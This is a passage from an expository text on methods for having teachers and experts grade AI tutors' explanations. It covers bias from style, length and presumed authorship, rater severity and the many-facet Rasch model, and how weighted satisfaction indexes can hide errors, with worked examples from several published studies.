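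It is easy to run a study that can't confirm this. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) had 165 people with programming knowledge rate explanations from 0 to 10. Each person saw six popular programming questions with three explanations for each. One explanation came from a model without retrieval, and the other two came from versions of the same model that could retrieve text from a textbook. Participants saw an accepted correct answer beside each explanation.

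Perceived correctness was high for all three, and access to the textbook made little difference. Sovrano and Bacchelli suggest this is because the models had probably already learned the answers to such popular questions and because they write fluently. The study can't separate these reasons because every explanation was fluent, and the high ratings may simply have been accurate.

Longer answers don't always get better grades from experts. Shin and colleagues had two experts judge replies from a programming tutor, and longer replies tended to score lower. The correlation between length and overall quality was between −0.20 and −0.23. It was about −0.30 for providing guidance and close to zero for the accuracy of that guidance. The experts may have disliked long replies as such, or the tutor may have written more when it couldn't find the student's mistake and had to cover several possibilities.

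Researchers can test whether style moves the grade by changing an answer's style and keeping its content, the reverse of the test with damaged answers. In the physics study, they could take 20 answers, half of them with a mistake, and write a confident and a hesitant version of each. Each teacher would see only one version of any answer. Suppose teachers give eight of the ten wrong answers a 2 or less for technical accuracy when the tone is hesitant, but only five when it is confident. With so few answers, that difference could still be chance, but a similar gap over a hundred answers would show that the confident tone was hiding errors. Researchers could test length the same way by writing a version that adds harmless repetition.

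As a simple precaution, teachers can copy out the sentence that gives the main reason before they score technical accuracy. In Answer A, that is the sentence about equal forces, and it looks much weaker without the details of the rooftop and the thud.

Researchers can also ask every model for answers of similar length. *ConvoLearn*, for example, prompted Claude and Gemini to reply in two or three sentences. This makes it fairer to compare the explanations, but it hides a real fault if a model normally rambles. Adjusting the scores for length afterwards can also hide a real difference. If a longer answer is better because it includes a second example, the adjustment removes credit it earned.

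### Who the grader thinks wrote the answer

A teacher who distrusts AI may score an answer lower after learning that a model wrote it. What a teacher believes about the author can also change how carefully they read. A sceptic who knows that Answer A came from a chatbot might check the physics, find the mistake that a trusting colleague missed, and give a lower but more accurate score.

Hiding the authors' names removes the most obvious source of this bias. The 31 teachers in *ConvoLearn* saw the dialogues in random order and without names, but no comparison group saw the names, so the study doesn't show how much hiding them affected the grades.

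Graders may also recognise who wrote an answer even when names are hidden. In that study, Claude and Gemini had instructions to close the final turn clearly, with "So to sum up..." as an example. A teacher who saw that phrase in several dialogues could start to group them by author. Human authors can be recognisable too, for example by the typos and lower-case style that raters noticed in the real teacher's replies in the 2023 competition.

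One check on blinding is to ask the teachers, after they finish grading, to guess who wrote each answer. With two possible authors, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so if 45 of 60 guesses are right, the blinding has partly failed. That failure may not have affected the scores. Even if guesses and scores are linked, teachers may have scored an answer higher because they thought a person wrote it, or guessed that a person wrote it because they liked it.

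Researchers can test more clearly whether an answer's supposed author affects its grade by assigning authorship labels at random. For example, each teacher might grade 40 answers, 20 labelled "written by a teacher" and 20 "written by AI", with each answer carrying each label for about half of the teachers. If the average grade is 3.9 under the teacher label and 3.5 under the AI label, the label probably caused the difference, because the texts are the same. This method requires misleading the graders, so researchers should tell them the truth afterwards.

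### Order and fatigue

How good an answer looks depends partly on the answers the teacher has just read. Answer B seems friendly after three dry derivations but dull straight after Answer A. Teachers may also need to grade a dozen answers before their standard settles, and their attention fades towards the end.

Giving each teacher the answers in a different random order spreads these effects over both models but doesn't remove them. In a small study, chance can still put most of one model's answers near the end, so it is better to arrange the order deliberately, so that each model comes first equally often and has the same share of early and late places. Grading all of one model's answers before the other's is the worst choice, because any change in the teacher's standard then looks like a difference between the models.

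Short sessions reduce fatigue. *ConvoLearn*'s teachers each read only about 12 to 15 dialogues. Shin and colleagues' two experts each had 249 exchanges to grade, and the team met halfway through to review the rules. Some researchers also remove careless graders afterwards, though this doesn't catch a conscientious teacher who is tired. Sovrano and Bacchelli dropped 55 of their 220 recruits for spending less than six minutes on the 18 explanations or giving every one of them a 10.

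Repeated items can show whether a teacher's grading has changed over time. Suppose a physics teacher unknowingly grades 20 of the early answers again near the end, and the scores are 0.4 points lower on average. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the average is 0.8 / √20, or about 0.18. The fall is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be chance. It may come from fatigue or from a standard that rose as the teacher saw more good answers. The repeated scores don't show which, but in either case comparing the teacher's early scores with the late ones could be misleading.

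The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the change that matters. Sunkavalli tried the method on model judges, whose scoring can change when a company updates the model. A fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest, 19 points on a scale of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

### Strict and lenient teachers

Severity is a grader's tendency to give lower scores than other graders, whatever the answer. It can invalidate a comparison between two models if different teachers grade each one. Having every teacher grade both models equally often avoids this problem, because a strict teacher then lowers both averages.

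Suppose two models write equally good answers, and teachers mark each answer as meeting a criterion or not. A teacher of average severity would pass half of each model's answers. A strict teacher, with a severity of +1 log-odds (a unit the next part explains), grades the first model and passes 27% of its answers. A lenient teacher, with a severity of −1, grades the second and passes 73%. Anyone comparing those figures would conclude that the second model is clearly better, and grading more answers in the same way would only make the error look more certain.

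Real differences in severity between raters can be much smaller. In the essay data that Sunkavalli used, the two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale. In *ConvoLearn*, teachers' severities had a standard deviation of about 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 8% of the range. Training may explain some of this gap, but the tasks were also very different.

### The many-facet Rasch model

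The many-facet Rasch model calculates the chance that a particular grader will pass a particular answer on a particular criterion. It estimates each grader's severity separately from the quality of the answers.

A strict teacher's effect can't be a fixed number of percentage points subtracted from every answer's chance of passing, because that fails for weak answers. If most teachers would pass an answer 10% of the time, a teacher who is 20 points stricter would have to pass it −10% of the time.

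Odds solve half of this problem because they have no upper limit. If p is the chance of a pass, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a chance of 50% means odds of 1, and a chance of 73% means odds of about 2.7. Odds can't fall below zero, but their natural logarithm can be any number. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 27% has log-odds of −1. Whatever the model subtracts on this scale, the result converts back to a chance between 0% and 100%. Subtracting a severity of 1 lowers an answer's chance of a pass from 50% to 27%, but lowers a very good answer's chance only from 95% to 87%. This is realistic, since even strict teachers pass an excellent answer.

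The chance of a pass should rise with the quality of the answer, q, and fall with the difficulty of the criterion, d. The simplest formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = q − d

This is the basic Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests, with a pupil's ability in place of q. When quality equals difficulty, the chance of a pass is 50%. Adding graders takes one more term, the severity s:

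log(p / (1 − p)) = q − d − s

The answer, the criterion and the grader are the "facets" in the model's name. For the two teachers above, q − d is 0, so the log-odds are −1 for the strict teacher and +1 for the lenient one. These convert to the probabilities of 27% and 73%.

The formula also shows how anyone can learn a teacher's severity without knowing how good the answers really are. Take the answers that both teachers graded, and keep only those where they disagreed. According to the model, the number that only the lenient teacher passed, divided by the number that only the strict teacher passed, should be about

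e^(s_strict − s_lenient)

Quality and difficulty cancel out because both teachers judged the same answers on the same criterion. With severities of +1 and −1, the ratio of answers passed only by the lenient teacher to answers passed only by the strict one is e², or about 7.4. So if those counts are 74 and 10, the teachers' severities differ by about 2. In practice, software estimates all the qualities, difficulties and severities together, but it relies on this same information.

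Correcting for teachers' severity can reverse which model scores higher. Suppose the strict teacher passes 40% of one model's answers and the lenient teacher passes 60% of the other's. If we assume for simplicity that a given model's answers don't vary in quality, the first model's log-odds of passing are −0.41. Adding back the strict teacher's severity of 1 gives 0.59, or a 64% chance of passing with an average teacher. The same correction lowers the second model from 60% to 36%, so the first model now leads.

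For scores from 1 to 5, the model compares each score with the one below it:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = q − d − s − t_k

The threshold t_k describes how hard it is to get from one score to the next. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the version with these thresholds to people's ratings of summaries and, separately, to language models' ratings.

Thresholds also show whether graders use the scale as its designers intended. Each step up should be harder than the last. If getting from 3 to 4 is harder than getting from 4 to 5, then 4 is not the most likely score at any level of quality, and the rubric probably needs fewer levels. Graders can agree with one another even when the scale doesn't work. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found thresholds out of order when nine language models rated how far online comments called for violence,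 although the models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758).

The model sets the panel's average severity at zero, so it can't detect that the whole panel is too strict or that Answer A misled every teacher. It also assumes that a teacher's scores on different criteria are separate pieces of evidence about an answer. Halo breaks this assumption, because four scores based on one impression carry little more information than one score, so the estimates look more precise than they are.

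### Two experts and a programming tutor

Shin and colleagues applied the model to CodeHelp, a tutor that gives programming hints without revealing the solution. They used 249 exchanges, one per student, from a university C++ course. Two experts judged every reply on five criteria, which gave 2,490 judgements. On four criteria, the experts could also answer "partial", which the researchers counted as not met.

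The two experts' estimated severities were −0.036 and +0.036. For an answer with an even chance of a pass, that changes the chance by about 2 percentage points, so neither expert was noticeably stricter overall. But a single severity per expert can hide differences between criteria that cancel out. The first expert said that the tutor had located the mistake in 54% of replies, and the second said so in 48%. The second expert judged the next step correct more often than the first, at 87% against 83%. A model with a separate severity for each expert on each criterion could have shown these differences.

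The researchers also compared the experts' judgements with automatic measures of the text, including its length, readability and similarity to the student's question. Most correlations were between −0.30 and 0.30, and those with the accuracy of the guidance were mostly near zero.

The difficulty estimates are harder to trust. The table shows how often the two experts marked each criterion as met, next to the model's estimates.

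| Criterion | Marked as met | Estimated difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the mistake | 52% | 1.52 |
| Locates the mistake | 51% | 1.55 |
| Provides guidance | 40% | 0.00 |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | −1.58 |
| Next step is correct | 85% | −1.49 |

The "providing guidance" criterion has the lowest pass rate but only a middling difficulty. It should come out as the hardest, because both experts judged every reply on every criterion, and in a Rasch model the raw totals then determine the order of the criteria. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, gives this sufficiency of sum scores as one reason for the Rasch model's special status.

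Shin and colleagues' version of the statistical model adds a term for whether the student had supplied enough information, but the term is too small to explain the mismatch between the model's estimates and the experts' grades. With that term and the reported spread of quality included, the estimates imply that the tutor identified the mistake in about 25% of replies, whereas the experts recorded 52%. For providing guidance, the estimates imply about 54%, and the experts recorded 40%.

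The paper reports both sets of figures without explaining why they conflict. Its main conclusion, that the tutor is weakest at diagnosing mistakes, depends on the estimated difficulties, while the pass rates suggest that the tutor is weaker at giving guidance. For now, the pass rates seem safer to rely on, because the experts barely differed in severity, so there was little to correct.

### Does the correction change the ranking?

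Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) found that correcting for rater effects changed which language model ranked first. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, they reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models from 2020 or earlier. By plain averages, T5 ranked first among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

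Their version of the model gives each rater their own thresholds as well as a severity. The thresholds matter for graders who avoid the ends of the scale. A teacher who gives excellent answers a 4 and terrible ones a 2 is too harsh on the first group and too lenient on the second, so a single severity can't describe that teacher's grading. One of the 15 raters was both severe and inclined to give middle scores.

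Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. That is hard to reconcile with the design, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered the scores of all 19. The researchers also had to fit a separate statistical model to each source because they couldn't estimate a joint one. Each fit has its own zero point, so a quality of 1 may not mean the same thing for different sources. They describe the results as a proof of concept, and the new ranking probably deserves no more weight than that.

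### A simpler correction

A mixed-effects model does a similar job and is easier to read because it works in points on the original scale:

score = average for the model + adjustment for the teacher + leftover

The adjustment is negative for a strict teacher and positive for a lenient one. The software assumes that the adjustments vary around zero and estimates how widely. *ConvoLearn* used this method and added a term to the model for the teaching skill that each dialogue was meant to show. The teachers' adjustments had a variance of 0.11, which gives the standard deviation of 0.33 points.

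The gap between the best and worst models' averages was also 0.33, so a typical difference in strictness was as large as the main result. If each teacher had graded only one model, with about ten teachers per model, differences in strictness alone would typically have moved two models' averages apart by about 0.15 points. Every teacher rated all three models' dialogues on the same questions, which avoided this problem.

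The published coefficients seem to be mislabeled. Every teacher rated all three models, so the adjusted differences should be almost the same as the raw ones. But the paper puts Gemini 0.27 points above the small model the researchers had trained, when the raw difference is 0.33, and Claude 0.07 points below the small model, when Claude's raw average is 0.07 higher. Both numbers make sense if the software was comparing the other two models with Claude, since Gemini's raw average is about 0.27 above Claude's and the small model's is 0.07 below it. The order of the three models doesn't change, but the reported p-value of 0.025 would then belong to Gemini's lead over Claude.

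The simpler mixed-effects model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. That is reasonable when scores spread over the middle of the scale, as they did here. When most answers get a 5, a lenient teacher can't score those answers any higher, and the Rasch model's thresholds handle this better. The mixed-effects model is probably enough for comparing two language models with three physics teachers as graders, though three teachers are too few to estimate well how much teachers in general vary.

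### How graders must overlap

No formula can correct for severity unless the graders' work overlaps. Suppose one teacher grades only the first model's answers and another grades only the second's. If the first model does worse, its answers may be weaker or its teacher may be stricter. The Rasch formula fits both stories equally well, because adding 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of the teacher who graded them leaves every predicted chance the same:

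(q + 1) − d − (s + 1) = q − d − s

Software may still print a result in this situation, but it comes from the software's assumptions rather than the scores. The table compares four ways to divide the work.

| Who grades what | Can severity be separated from quality? |
| --- | --- |
| Each teacher grades a different model | No |
| Each teacher grades a random share of both models' answers, with none in common | Only by assuming that the shares are equally good |
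| Teachers 1 and 2 share some answers, and teachers 2 and 3 share others | Yes, but the comparison of teachers 1 and 3 is less certain |
| All three share some answers and split the rest at random | Yes |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five graders per answer but warn that this isn't enough by itself. If three teachers grade half of the answers and three others grade the other half, every answer has three scores, but nothing connects the two groups. At least one teacher, and preferably several, has to grade answers from both halves.

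The correction for strictness is more precise when both teachers grade more of the same answers. If the differences between their scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, five shared answers estimate the difference in strictness with a standard error of 0.40 points, which is too large for studying a gap of 0.3 points between models. Thirty shared answers reduce the standard error to 0.16 points. The shared answers should come from both models and include weak and good ones, because a teacher who is strict about Answer A's kind of mistake may not be strict about Answer B's plain prose.

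## What does an overall satisfaction index hide?

After teachers have scored a model's answers on several criteria, researchers often combine the averages into an overall satisfaction index. The index is usually a weighted mean:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the model's average scores on the four criteria, and w₁ to w₄ are the assigned weights, which add up to 1. If every weight is 0.25, the index is the plain mean.

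Suppose the three physics teachers then grade both models' answers to 40 questions, and Answer A is worse than most of Model A's other answers. Model A usually gets the main reason right but adds a smaller false claim, so the teachers give it a 3 for technical accuracy. Model B makes no mistakes but writes less vividly.

| | Technical accuracy | Expressiveness | Usefulness | Learner fit | Plain mean |
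| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

Anyone who saw only the last column would think the models were equally good. A teacher who can't check every answer would probably want model B, but a museum that has a physicist correct every text before printing might reasonably prefer model A.

Changing the weights can break the tie in favor of either model, even though the teachers' scores stay the same. If accuracy gets 40% of the weight and the other three criteria get 20% each, model B leads by 4.4 to 4.0. If accuracy gets 10% and the others get 30% each, model A leads by 4.5 to 4.1. When the other three criteria are weighted equally, B leads whenever accuracy gets more than 25%.

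Choosing the weights therefore means deciding what matters. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about measures of school teachers' work. It shows how to calculate the best weights for predicting a chosen outcome, but policymakers first have to make a value judgement about which outcomes count.

### Indexes and overall judgements

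Researchers can also ask graders directly for an overall judgement. Salinas et al. (2026), for example, had sixteen law professors compare pairs of answers to contract-law questions. The professors gave one overall preference per pair and flagged harmful answers separately.

With a direct judgement, each grader decides privately what matters. This is more flexible than an index, because a professor can forgive dull writing in an answer about a legal rule and mark it down in one about policy. But the judgement may include things that no criterion covers.

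For example, in *Research on the Application of Large Language Models in Automatic Question Generation* (2024), five experienced teachers scored questions for a high-school computing course, some written by people and some by the Chinese model ChatGLM. The two sets did not differ significantly on fit or clarity, but did on how willing the teachers were to use them. In interviews, the teachers said they were willing to adopt ChatGLM because it would lighten their workload, which is a good reason to use a tool but not a quality of the questions. With only five teachers, the study could also have missed real differences in fit and clarity.

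Researchers can estimate how much weight teachers give each criterion in their overall judgements by collecting an overall score and the four criterion scores for the same answers. A regression of the overall score on the criterion scores shows, for example, how much the overall score tends to rise when accuracy rises by one point and the other three scores stay the same. If the criterion scores predict the overall score badly, the teachers are either scoring inconsistently or judging something the rubric leaves out.

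No published study seems to combine exactly the four criteria of the physics rubric into a satisfaction index. The closest may be *Soro* (2026), which describes a Tajik-language chatbot. In a survey, 53 teachers gave the chatbot an average of 4.27 out of 5 across six questions. They scored its language at 4.47 and both its accuracy and its usefulness for preparing lessons at 4.15. The survey didn't score learner fit separately, but teachers were also asked whether they would recommend the chatbot (4.42) and use it daily (4.11).

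The overall score of 4.27 is higher than the scores for accuracy and usefulness because it includes higher scores for language and willingness to recommend. *Soro* links the lower accuracy score to occasional factual errors on local topics, which made teachers less confident about letting the chatbot work unsupervised. A school deciding whether pupils could use the chatbot alone would need the accuracy score of 4.15 more than the overall score.

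### When charm pays for error

Using a weighted mean assumes that a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another, and the weights determine by how much. With equal weights, one extra point for expressiveness makes up for one lost point for accuracy. If accuracy has a weight of 40% and expressiveness 20%, it takes two extra points. Model A is two points behind on accuracy, but it is one point ahead on expressiveness and half a point ahead on both usefulness and learner fit, so with equal weights it ties overall.

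Some of these trade-offs are sensible. Few teachers would mind slightly plainer prose if the vocabulary suited their class better. Letting an appealing style make up for an error is harder to accept. Answer A scored 2, 5, 1 and 5 on the four criteria, so its unweighted mean is 3.25, above the middle of the scale, even though its explanation is wrong.

The vivid writing in Answer A may even do harm, because pupils could remember a vivid mistake longer than a dull one. A weighted mean can't reflect this, because vivid writing raises it by the same amount whether the physics is right or wrong.

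An overall score can also hide failures on criteria other than accuracy. Under Chen and colleagues' rubric, feedback that gave away the answer and feedback that misled the student both earned 5 out of 10. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 small language models as tutors for middle-school pupils programming a virtual robot. A larger model scored the replies, and a person reviewed its judgements. One tutor, gpt-oss, earned 64% of the points overall but only 6% of those for giving a hint instead of the solution.

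Both figures are possible because the benchmark scored hinting on only eight of the 17 questions and gave it 16 of the 272 points, or about 6%. If gpt-oss had hinted perfectly every time, its total would have risen only to about 70%. The total could easily mislead a school looking for a tutor that won't do pupils' work for them.

### Assigned weight and effective weight

The weight that researchers assign to a criterion can be very different from its influence on the ranking. Suppose accuracy has 40% of the weight, but every model scores about 4.9 on it. Accuracy then adds about 1.96 points to every model's index and hardly affects which model comes first. The effective weight measures a criterion's actual influence:

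effective weight = Cov(w × x, index) / Var(index)

The variance in the denominator measures how much the index differs between models. The covariance measures how much the weighted criterion rises and falls with the index. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1.

For example, suppose the researchers compare ten models, and the scores on the four criteria are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the models are nearly equal on accuracy but vary a lot in expressiveness.

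| Criterion | Standard deviation between models | Effective weight if each criterion is assigned 25% | Effective weight if accuracy is assigned 40% and the others 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical accuracy | 0.2 | 4% | 14% |
| Expressiveness | 0.8 | 64% | 57% |
| Usefulness | 0.4 | 16% | 14% |
| Learner fit | 0.4 | 16% | 14% |

Accuracy has twice the assigned weight of expressiveness but only a quarter of its influence on the ranking. If all ten models are accurate, nobody has a reason to prefer one for its accuracy, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But calling the index "40% accuracy" would be misleading, because the ranking mostly reflects style.

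An effective weight also depends on which models are compared. If an eleventh model were added with an average of 2 for accuracy, accuracy's effective weight would be much larger. If the totals are all equal, as they are for the two models tied at 4.25, their variance is zero and the effective weight is undefined.

The problem is familiar in education. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding Nominal and Effective Weights in School Accountability Systems* (2019) warns that the weights American states assign to indicators of school quality often don't match how much each indicator influences a school's rating.

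*What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's own contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. Teachers' scores usually are correlated, partly because of the halo effect, so the criteria's effective weights are less clear-cut. If lively answers also get higher scores for usefulness, there is no single correct way to divide the two criteria's shared influence on the total between them, though the formula above is one reasonable way.

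A criterion can also contribute more to the random error in an index than to the real differences. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) gives the example of an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four longer questions, weighted 60 to 40. The four longer questions account for 42% of the real differences between candidates, close to their planned weight, but 68% of the random error. A criterion on which teachers agree poorly could have the same effect in a satisfaction index.

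### Four AI tutors in Nepal

An index of very high scores can hide serious weaknesses. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, all since replaced by newer versions, on science and mathematics from Nepal's curriculum for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked the answers as pass or fail on seven criteria. The overall score is the mean of the seven pass rates, so each criterion has an assigned weight of 14.3%. The effective weights in the last column follow from the published pass rates.

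| Criterion | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 | Effective weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does what the prompt asks | 97.7% | 99.7% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 2% |
| Facts are correct | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 8% |
| Clear for the grade | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 77.5% | 28% |
| Examples suit Nepal | 97.8% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 80.1% | 35% |
| Holds interest | 99.1% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 19% |
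| Harmless | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Solution is correct | 98.1% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 8% |
| Overall | 97.6% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 90.8% | |

Kimi K2 scored 90.8% overall, but more than a fifth of its answers were unclear for the grade, and a fifth used examples that didn't suit pupils in Nepal, such as prices in US dollars. In grade 5 mathematics, 39% of its answers used unsuitable examples. The overall score hides these failures because it averages over criteria, grades and subjects.

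Every model passed the harmless-content criterion every time, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it raises the totals and narrows the gaps between them. Without this criterion, Kimi K2 would score 89.3%, and GPT-4o's lead over Kimi K2 would grow from 6.8 to 7.9 points. Harmful content is worth checking for, but avoiding it shouldn't count for a seventh of a model's marks.

The criteria for correct facts and correct solutions together have 29% of the assigned weight but only 16% of the effective weight. The ranking depends mostly on clarity and local examples, which is reasonable for a school in Nepal, but a school elsewhere might not care about local examples. If that school dropped the local examples criterion, Claude Sonnet 4 would overtake GPT-4o, by 97.8% to 97.6%. Acharya and colleagues don't give the number of questions or graders, so differences this small could be due to chance.

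The overall score also can't show how many answers were good in every respect. If the graders applied all seven criteria to every answer, between 36% and 78% of Kimi K2's answers passed them all. The lower figure applies if no answer failed more than one criterion, and the higher one if every answer that failed any criterion was unclear. For GPT-4o the range is 83% to 91%. Pupils need each answer to be correct and clear, so this share would probably be more useful to a school than the average pass rate.

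### What produced the gap between pupils and models in a Korean study

Park and Han compared scores criterion by criterion to see how language models outscored Korean pupils at essay writing. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Pupils wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 each wrote six after being prompted to write at primary, middle-school or high-school level.

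The models averaged 71.79 points and the pupils 53.44, a lead of 18.35. The total is the sum of the points from all 16 criteria, so each criterion's share of the lead is easy to calculate. The table shows the five criteria that added most to the lead and all four that reduced it.

| Criterion (maximum) | Pupils | Models | Points added to the models' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling and standard language (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
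| Register suited to an essay (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Enough evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| No needless repetition of words (5) | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Creative wording (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

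Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the lead. Every reader gave full marks for spelling to every essay written by a model, and 70 of the models' 72 register scores were also the maximum. But the pupils averaged higher than every model on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2 for the highest average on creative wording.

Scores near the maximum had a different effect here than in Nepal. A criterion loses its influence only if everything being compared scores near the top. The Korean pupils scored lower on spelling, so it separated them from the models more than any other criterion did. In a comparison of the four models alone, spelling would have no influence.

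The three readers disagreed about creativity and natural phrasing, so their scores don't clearly show that the pupils were more creative or wrote more natural Korean than the models. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three readers was 0.821 for the total score but only 0.231 for natural phrasing, 0.405 for creative content and 0.361 for creative wording. On natural phrasing, one reader scored every model above the pupils, another gave the pupils 4.17 out of 5 and GPT-4o zero, and the third gave both a 5. The rubric probably contributed to the disagreement, since it described only two scores for natural phrasing, 0 for "inappropriate" and 5 for "appropriate".

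It would have taken a large change in the weights to put the pupils ahead. Natural phrasing and the two kinds of creativity carry 25% of the points. Their combined share would have to rise to about 61% for the pupils to catch up, if the criteria within each group kept their relative weights. Park and Han also tried weighting all 16 criteria equally, and then weighting content, organisation and expression equally. The pupils stayed last both times, but Solar and Llama 3.1 swapped places when the three areas counted equally.

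The choice of criteria is a bigger worry than the weights, because changing the weights can't correct for criteria the readers left out. Before writing the rubric, the readers had tried to identify the model-written essays in an earlier set, learned the answers and discussed the features they had noticed. They may have built some of those features into the criteria. They also gave expression 50 of the 100 points, compared with 10 of 45 in the official framework they adapted.

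The total also hides the effect of age. The pupils' average rose from 42.50 in primary school to 64.00 in high school, while the models' lead shrank from 24.75 points to 8.63. This pattern is tentative because there were only two pupils' essays at each level. The readers used the same rubric for every level, so a model told to write like a primary-school pupil could gain points by writing like someone much older, and a high total is not evidence that the models wrote at the level they were asked for.

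### The case for an index

The Korean figures also contain an argument for totals, since the total was much more reliable than some of its parts. Random errors on different criteria partly cancel out when researchers add the scores, much as different graders' errors do in the Spearman-Brown formula. He (2009), in *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*, gives the general formula. If all n criteria have the same weight, spread and reliability r, and every pair has the same correlation c, it simplifies to

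reliability of the index = (r + (n − 1) × c) / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If four criteria each have a reliability of 0.5 and correlate with one another at 0.4, the index has a reliability of (0.5 + 1.2) / (1 + 1.2), or about 0.77. If the criteria are uncorrelated, its reliability is 0.5. So such an index is more reliable than its parts only if the criteria tend to rise and fall together, which is also when separate scores add the least information.

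The formula assumes that errors on different criteria are independent, so if there is a halo effect, 0.77 is too high.

The 0.821 in the Korean study is probably also due in large part to the wide gap between pupils and models. All three readers gave the pupils a lower average total than any of the models, but they disagreed on which model was best. Two put Qwen2 first and one put GPT-4o. The total may be much less reliable for ranking the models than for separating them from the pupils.

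Researchers could choose weights that make the index as reliable as possible, as He describes. In the Korean study, this would probably mean giving creativity less weight, only because readers found it hard to agree on. He also cites a finding that a total can become less reliable yet better at predicting an outside measure, so maximum reliability is a poor goal on its own.

The practical case for an index is stronger. A school that can pay for only one AI tutor has to rank the candidates. If researchers publish only separate scores, each reader will combine them informally, with weights that nobody else can see. If researchers publish an index with weights they fixed before seeing the results, readers can criticize those weights. The index also prevents a company from advertising whichever criterion its model won.

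An index also reduces false positives. If two models are equally good and researchers test four independent criteria at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A single test on the index keeps that chance at 5%.

### Alternatives to the plain mean

Researchers who want a ranking can use several methods to limit how much a high score on one criterion offsets a low score on another, or to show how much the weights matter. The table shows some of these methods applied to the two physics models.

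| Method | Model A | Model B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 4.25 | 4.25 | Tie |
| Weighted mean, 40% on accuracy | 4.0 | 4.4 | B leads |
| Weighted mean, 10% on accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | A leads |
| Plain mean, with a minimum of 4 for accuracy | Fails | 4.25 | Only B qualifies |
| Geometric mean | 4.17 | 4.23 | B leads narrowly |
| Weights from comparing criteria in pairs | 3.83 | 4.50 | B leads |

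The simplest remedy is to publish the score on every criterion next to the index. In Lane and Kageler's study, the models qwen3.6 and deepseek-r1 had nearly equal totals, at 78% and 77%. But qwen3.6 earned only 24% of the points for conciseness, while deepseek-r1 earned 76%. For telling the pupil what to do next, qwen3.6 earned 82% and deepseek-r1 62%. A teacher whose pupils give up on long replies could use those figures. Reports should also give the agreement between graders on each criterion, or readers may put too much trust in a score like the Korean one for natural phrasing.

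A minimum score for accuracy prevents an appealing style from making up for errors. If models need at least 4 for technical accuracy, model A fails, however well it writes. The law professors' separate flag for harmful answers could serve the same purpose. It is better to apply the minimum to single answers than to a model's average, because a model that gets a 5 for accuracy on 85% of its answers and a 1 on the rest averages 4.4 and would pass, even though 15% of its answers reach a false conclusion. The researchers could instead require, say, that 95% of answers score at least 4.

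With a minimum score, whether a model passes can depend on tiny differences near the cut-off. A model with 3.95 fails and one with 4.05 passes, though another panel of teachers might well reverse those results. Grading more answers from models near the cut-off would help.

The geometric mean is a milder option. It multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so that one low score pulls the result down further than it pulls down the plain mean:

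model A: (3 × 5 × 4.5 × 4.5)^(1/4) ≈ 4.17

model B: (5 × 4 × 4 × 4)^(1/4) ≈ 4.23

Model B now leads, but model A would catch up if its usefulness score rose from 4.5 to about 4.74. Even a model that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 on everything else gets 3.34. The penalty for a low score also depends on where the scale starts. If the same five levels ran from 0 to 4, that model would get zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. It seems odd that the way researchers number the levels can make such a large difference.

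Researchers can also calculate the index under many weightings and report how often each model wins. If they draw the weights at random, with every possible combination equally likely, model A wins about 57% of the time and model B about 43%. Many of those combinations give accuracy so little weight that few physics teachers would accept them, so this result is only weak evidence in favour of A.

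It is more useful to ask what readers have to believe for one model to win. Model B's lead is

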